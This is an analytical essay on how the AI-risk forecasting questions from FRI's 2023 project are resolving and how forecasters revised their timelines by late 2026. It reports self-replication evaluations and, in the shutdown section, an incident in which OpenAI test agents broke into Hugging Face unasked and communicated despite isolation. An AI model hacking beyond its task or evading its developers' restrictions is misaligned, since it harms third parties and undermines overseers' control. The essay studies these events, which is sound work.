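Pan and colleagues also tested replication directly. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves, one in 50% of its trials and the other in 90%. The models did this on computers where they were already running, with software that helped them act. A result like this might satisfy the condition about copying without impressing the skeptics.

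*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a more demanding test from Britain's AI Security Institute, broke replication down into the steps a model would need to spread and survive without help. The models of the time managed many of these steps but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that these models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. AI has improved so much since then that the result is poor evidence about the models of December 2026.

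I therefore count the METR question as open, though the conditions about copying and resources are closer to being met than the one about shutdown. The break-in also shows how much a carefully worded question can miss. Blake, one of the skeptics, had thought models were far less likely to do such things unprompted than when evaluators tried to get them to. The agents at Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for, in the real world and in large numbers. That seems closer to what Blake thought unlikely than passing a laboratory test would be, but it doesn't count towards a yes unless an evaluator finds the three abilities.

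### Did OpenAI shut down a power-seeking system?

The break-in fits the shutdown question much better. Hacking and getting around the developers' restrictions both count as power-seeking on FRI's list. The agents broke into another company and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, so they appear to have done both. A leading AI model also costs far more to develop than FRI's $10 million minimum.

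OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack fits FRI's word "autonomously", even though OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity and had asked them to hack.

Whether the remaining condition, the shutdown, was met depends on what counts as an AI system. If stopping the agents' runs counts as disabling one, the condition was almost certainly met, because no company would knowingly let its agents keep attacking another company. If the system is the underlying model, OpenAI must have tried to withdraw or delete it, and the break-in alone isn't enough evidence of that. FRI didn't define "AI system" or name anyone to decide. In 2023 the distinction may have seemed unimportant, since people mostly thought of an AI as a single thing you could turn off. By 2026 one model could be running as a thousand agents, and a developer could stop all of them and start another thousand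 the next day.

I lean towards saying the literal conditions were met, but a judge could reasonably disagree. The question was one of the skeptics' top five, and the median skeptic would have doubled their estimate of the risk after a yes. But it's hard to see why anyone should do that if the answer depends on whether stopping some processes counts as a shutdown. The agents' behavior is much more informative than how OpenAI stopped them.

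### Disasters, laws and investment

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but FRI's lowest threshold for a warning shot is 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage within three days. I know of no AI-caused event that comes near that.

Cyberattacks could make this difficult to judge in future. FRI clarified in May 2023 that it meant the kind of economic damage that appears in lists of costly disasters, not financial losses such as a fall in a company's share price. The cost of a cyberattack often builds up over weeks while people repair their systems, so much of it could fall outside the three days. For the escalating version, the panel would also have to agree that the damage depended on recent advances in AI, which gets harder to establish as it becomes normal to use AI to write and attack software.

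I count the question about mandatory testing as open. The two groups disagreed about it more than about any other question, so its outcome will be one of the best tests of whose political forecasts were better.

The indicator refers to the US government implementing "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed", without saying which systems or what kind of testing. A rule for medical software might qualify on a literal reading. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, which isn't quite the same as requiring them to run tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and FRI didn't say whether a rule that the government had introduced and then abolished before 2030 would count.

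The questions about Muehlhauser's policies have a similar problem. His list includes policies that a government can do a little of, such as funding alignment research, and others that it either adopts or doesn't, such as requiring a licence to develop the most advanced models. The short version counts policies that are "being implemented", which could include a small grant programme. The long version requires credible evidence of formal implementation, such as a statute, a regulation or an executive order, so it could resolve yes years after the short one.

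AI investment is the easiest of these indicators to assess. Companies are now investing far more in AI than they did in 2021. A crash could still come before 2030, but it would have to be extremely deep to reverse this.

### The remaining questions

Some of the other questions are about events that would be hard to miss, and I don't know of any that have happened. They include a declared war between major powers, an armed conflict between China and Taiwan, an enforced pause in AI research, an intergovernmental safety body with the US and China as members, an AI swinging an election, and a year of 15% world economic growth (a question with a 2070 deadline). They also include a theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accept and a language model that provably never describes violence.

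Other indicators could come true without anyone noticing. To settle the one about academic articles and top-ten apps, someone would have to show that AI alone had written them, which developers have little reason to disclose. I also wouldn't be surprised if a search today turned up the four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence.

The same difficulty affects the questions of whether a leading model has shown that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period (15% and 5%), whether an AI has deployed better AI software without permission, and whether the computing power needed for top performance has fallen a hundredfold within a month. A company could be the first to see either of the last two and not disclose it. One demonstration would settle the model car question, but someone would have to decide to have a robot build a Ferrari kit.

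Two more indicators depend on opinions. One requires three of the five alignment researchers to say that their estimates have halved, and people don't always announce such changes. The other requires a panel to decide whether one of the four leading AI laboratories is in a non-democratic country, which may depend on which laboratory the panel ranks fourth. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%.

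More than a dozen of the 37 questions name neither a judge nor a data source. That was reasonable for ten-minute forecasts, which FRI used to find out what mattered to people, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to score the forecasts.

### Why the early answers are mostly "yes"

The mathematics question could resolve yes as soon as someone found a proof, but it couldn't resolve no until the deadline, however little progress AI had made. Most of the 37 questions work this way, so nearly all of the ones that resolve early will resolve yes, which makes them an unrepresentative sample.

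This gives an early advantage to whoever gave higher probabilities. Suppose skeptics give each of ten events a 10% chance and concerned experts give each a 30% chance. If exactly one event happens, early on, the concerned experts move ahead by about 0.48 on the logarithmic score that FRI uses, because they gave it three times the probability. The skeptics then gain a little on each of the other nine questions as they expire and finish ahead by about 0.51, so a comparison made halfway through would have favored the wrong group.

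In FRI's project, the concerned group's median was higher on 30 of the 37 questions, the skeptics' was higher on four, and the two were tied on three. The one clear yes so far is among the four on which the skeptics were higher, as is the question about bug-free code. (The other two are the location of the leading laboratories and the long version of the question about US policy.) Because the concerned group's median was usually higher, you would expect most early yeses to favour that group, even if the skeptics turn out to be better forecasters overall. Two questions are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the early results don't fit the view that skeptics simply underestimated what AI would be able to do.

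Some of the questions can't resolve before 2030. The forecasting contest takes place that year, and so does the new survey of superforecasters that the skeptics most wanted to see. FRI also planned to use a Gallup poll at the start of 2030 to check whether at least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Another question is whether information technology and communications companies will make up more than 70% of the S&P 500 on 1 January 2030. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the skeptics 1%.

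The questions about average US growth, the gap between the political parties on AI, and the panel of experts from other fields are similarly delayed. Another question requires both that at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 relied on AI and that a breach killed or injured at least a hundred people. Nobody can complete the list of attacks until 2030.

A few questions could in practice resolve "no" a little early. If the war between major powers must have lasted a year by 1 January 2030, it would have to start by January 2029. A six-month pause that had to be complete by the end of 2030 would have to begin by the middle of that year. FRI's coding and model car questions expire at the start of 2030, while its METR question and the long version of its policy question run to the end of that year. The deadline for many of the others is just "by 2030", which could mean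 either.

The lack of a yes is some evidence even before the deadline, and the averaging rule lets us estimate how much it should change a forecast. Yael, a concerned participant, gave the METR question a 31.5% chance of a yes by the end of 2030. By December 2026, 42 of the 91 months between the project and that deadline had passed. If Yael thought a yes was equally likely in each month, given that none had come before, the chance of one by the deadline should now be about 18%. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no, so Yael's overall estimate of that risk should have fallen from 22.9% to about 21.4%.

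That is nearly half of the fall that Yael would expect from a final no. But few people who worry about AI think the chance is the same every month. Someone who expected the dangerous abilities to appear mostly in 2029 and 2030 would have learned very little from the first three and a half years. FRI didn't ask participants when they expected a yes.

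## Whether forecasters changed their views as results came in

Whether Yael's forecast has fallen is a separate question from whether it should have. Since 2022, forecasters have learned how accurate their near-term forecasts were, and many have changed the date by which they expect advanced AI. But the skeptics and concerned experts originally disagreed about the chance of catastrophe, and there is much less evidence on whether anyone has changed their mind about that.

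### How the 2022 forecasts scored

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first tournament questions to resolve, 38 of 172. It presumably reached 172 by counting each date within the original 59 questions separately. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reported that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

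Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
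| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores at once. I would treat them as not much more than one result, which makes the experts' lead real but modest. Multiplying the ratios together as if the results were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which is far too high. The two groups' median forecasts for 2030 on tests like these had been very similar, so the experts probably did better because they had given more probability to scores far above their median.

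The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Generally expecting the world to change slowly would have made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

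Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such questions mostly reward forecasters for expecting nothing dramatic, so the overall scores are hard to apply to the dispute about AI risk, which is over whether something dramatic will happen.

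FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks for 2100 were all close to zero. With this many participants, a strong link would probably have shown up, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim to have been the best forecasters in the tournament. But FRI measured accuracy on all subjects together, and four AI results are too few to rank people on AI alone.

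The next big batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be stronger evidence about which group is right than any single result so far.

### Whether people learned from their misses

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which people repeatedly forecast AI test scores. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin in the first year. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

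More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were mostly higher than average but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

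Todd attributes his mistake partly to doubting whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards, although he still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

Some cautious forecasts have held up. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The past few years have therefore matched the expectations of skeptics who thought AI would get much cleverer without quickly transforming the economy, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

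People can also be right about test scores and still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores for 2025. But it pointed out that someone could expect fast progress on tests and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, for example because they think the tests leave out something important.

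### FRI's panel of experts

The best evidence of change over time should come from asking the same people the same question twice. The essay *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) explains that a group's average may move because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can avoid this problem. It began in June 2025 and is due to survey experts, superforecasters and the public regularly for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The median skeptic in the 2023 project spent 80 hours, so the panel is better for studying the effect of news on people than the effect of arguments.

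In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists used a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

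| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, the gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the two groups ended about as far apart on AI extinction as they had started. The questions are too different to compare directly, but watching AI improve seems to have brought superforecasters closer to experts on AI's importance. Most individuals changed little. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

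The superforecasters on the panel now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. FRI asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. FRI also asked about AGI, which it defined as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

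The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hadn't asked about AGI in this form before, so these dates don't show a change in views. They are also forecasts of when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. This kind of wording is easy to misreport. A commenter under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* says that FRI had to revise its account of an earlier question to correct an error about similar wording.

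Even this panel underestimated how fast AI was improving. In the spring survey, experts expected the length of task that AI could do with 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

These results don't show that anyone became more afraid of AI, since a technology as important as agriculture could be very good or very bad. The superforecasters had just moved the most towards thinking AI would matter a great deal, but they were also more optimistic than the experts or the public. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

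### Forecasts of harm

The panel has since made a forecast of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the ninth survey, experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. A single survey can't show whether their views changed. The 2% also isn't comparable with the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100, because the people were different and the tournament's forecast covered fifty more years.

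Those fifty years may contain most of the danger. If the median panelist expects AGI around 2050, a forecast that stops in 2050 mostly covers the period before AGI exists. The two figures imply nearly the same annual risk before and after 2030, a little under 0.1% a year. Such a steady risk looks more like a forecast of accidents and misuse than of a dangerous moment when AI overtakes people, though some experts may expect such a moment without this showing in the survey's medians.

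To find out whether the original dispute has narrowed, FRI would need new forecasts of existential catastrophe from the original participants. I know of none from all 22 people in the 2023 project, or from the tournament's superforecasters as a group. The closest is the conditional trees study, in which eight superforecasters from the 2023 project gave new forecasts in the spring of 2024. Their average had risen, but mostly because of two people. They also made these forecasts more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in and the Millennium proofs.

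In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks and revise their answers as news comes in. The institute may soon have many repeated forecasts of catastrophe from these models, and it thinks they could be a useful input to the debate. They would also make it easy to test whether a model changes its forecast to the number it gave in advance. You can ask the model for a conditional forecast and then show it the news, though the result wouldn't tell you how people behave.

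### The changes of mind in November 2026

The most public changes of mind so far have been about dates. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and reported in early November 2026 that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain how the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed. They take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

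Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the forecasters on the team now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed theirs back during 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Under the averaging rule, we would expect honest forecasters to move in both directions. Their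 added confidence is less impressive, because it came just before a large revision.

Three days after the November update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He cites METR's report and the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's statement in September that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

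AI's progress in mathematics was another important reason. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. By the autumn of 2026 they were doing this in mathematics on a large scale. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at, because a company only needs to know whether a new method works and doesn't need a deep theory of why.

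Patel's old question to Amodei is the closest thing in these announcements to a crux named beforehand. He had publicly identified something AI couldn't do and changed his mind when AI did it, but he had attached no probability or deadline to it. He has also kept much of his earlier argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still thinks it is wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. He no longer thinks this weakness will hold up AI research. Kahneman described people who amend a theory slightly to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, whereas Patel's slight amendment led him to a drastically different conclusion.

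Later that month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the announced updates but thought many people were making up for having failed to update earlier. He asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

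This is a fair use of the averaging rule, because if you already expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying, your view should change only slightly when it does. The AI Futures Project has a reasonable defence, because it had published a low probability for what METR found, and Anthropic's September figures came out after the project's August forecast. Most people who changed their minds had published nothing so precise, so it is impossible to tell whether the results surprised them or they should have changed their minds earlier.

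None of these people said they had changed their views because of a crux agreed with an opponent in FRI's project. They also chose when to speak, and someone who read METR's report and kept the same date had less reason to write an essay about it. A list of announcements therefore exaggerates how much opinion has moved. Erdil, for example, still had a median of 2040 for full automation at the end of November.

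### How much an earlier date changes the risk

Expecting advanced AI sooner need not change a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 much. In 2023, the median skeptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and at the end of the project put the risk of existential catastrophe by that year at 0.12%. If someone with those answers thought all the risk came from powerful AI, and then learned that it was certain to arrive by 2100, their risk forecast would rise only to about 0.13%.

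It would matter more if powerful AI came early enough to leave decades for things to go wrong. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median forecast of extinction more than doubled. But the skeptics of 2023 had mainly disagreed with the concerned group about how long it would take to get from powerful AI to AI that dominates the world. The skeptics' median date for the latter was 2450. The claim that could threaten their position is the second half of Patel's argument, that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development bears on this claim much more directly than another record test score. Even so, a skeptic could accept the claim and still doubt that such an AI would want to kill everyone.

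For people who are already worried, an earlier date means less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and they want the industry to pause or slow down. But their summary gives no probability of catastrophe from before or after the change, so it doesn't show how much more worried they are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This can't be compared directly with the median concerned participant's forecast of 20%, because that participant was allowing for the possibility that people would slow down. The disaster Christiano has in mind may also be less severe than FRI's existential catastrophe.

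### What people said would move them, and what did

The 2023 project provides a little evidence on whether people can predict how their own views will change. The concerned group expected to learn little from several of the policy questions, but three members told Rosenberg and colleagues that they had lowered their forecasts because policymakers and the public were paying more attention.

One explanation is that people are bad at predicting how much a result will change their views. It's hard to imagine how you will feel about news before it arrives, and a ten-minute forecast gives you little time to try. Kahneman and Treisman had overestimated how much a result would change their minds, while these three participants may have underestimated it.

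But there are innocent explanations too. The group's medians don't show what those three individuals had said about policy, and they may have been the ones who expected it to matter. They may also have given some of their answers after the news had already affected them. Someone who had just lowered their forecast because governments were taking AI more seriously would already expect a testing requirement in 2028. The median concerned participant gave it an 80% chance, so it would not have been much of a surprise.

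The questions may also not have covered what mattered. One of the three participants said that a slowdown in AI research had come to seem more feasible, and the group said that an enforced six-month pause would be very good news. Someone with the group's median answers would start at 25%, give a pause a 5% chance, and go down to 9% if it happened. By the averaging rule, their forecast without a pause would be about 25.8%. For their overall forecast to fall to 20%, the chance of a pause would have to rise to about 35%, but the group's median was still only 5%.

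A greater chance of a formal pause therefore can't account for a fall of that size. Participants seem more likely to have been responding to something vaguer, such as a sense that people in power would take the problem seriously and do many small things about it. FRI asked about particular laws, an international body and a very demanding opinion poll, but none of its questions measured this. I think this gap in the questions explains more of the mismatch than bad self-prediction does, though the only evidence is brief comments from three people.

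### When it is fair to reinterpret a result

The mathematics question would now make a better test, because it has been answered. Going by its 2023 answers, the concerned group should have become slightly less worried in September 2026. I doubt it did, because Patel treated the mathematics results as a sign that superintelligence was close, and Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning.

If FRI asked the concerned participants again and found them more worried, that wouldn't prove they had broken their word. FRI had asked them about any success by 2030, which could have meant a specialised program that solved one problem after years of work. According to Patel, OpenAI's system took 88 hours, and hundreds of other important results came out around the same time. Someone could reasonably find success by 2030 mildly reassuring in general but be alarmed that it happened this way.

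However, a skeptic could say the same about almost any result. If METR found that AI could copy itself and resist shutdown, James might decide that the models had only just passed. But he said so in 2023, before anyone knew the answer, so it was a prediction about weak passes rather than an excuse. FRI could ask for more predictions like this by splitting up a question in advance, with one forecast if AI solves a famous problem before 2027 and another if it does so in 2029, or separate forecasts for a narrow system and a general one.

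The AI Futures Project reinterpreted its forecasts openly. Its model works as a large set of conditional forecasts, so the team could keep its published assumptions and select only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for AI that could replace the best researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

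Lifland and colleagues settled on some time in 2027 as likely, rather than simply adopting the February date, and began looking for reasons why their model had been wrong. This was sensible, because when something happens that a model gave a probability of less than 4%, it is evidence about the model as well as the future, and a reason to trust the model's other conditional forecasts less. Similarly, a participant who is badly surprised by 2030 has good reason to revisit the reasoning behind the numbers they gave in 2023, including their estimate of how far their views would move.
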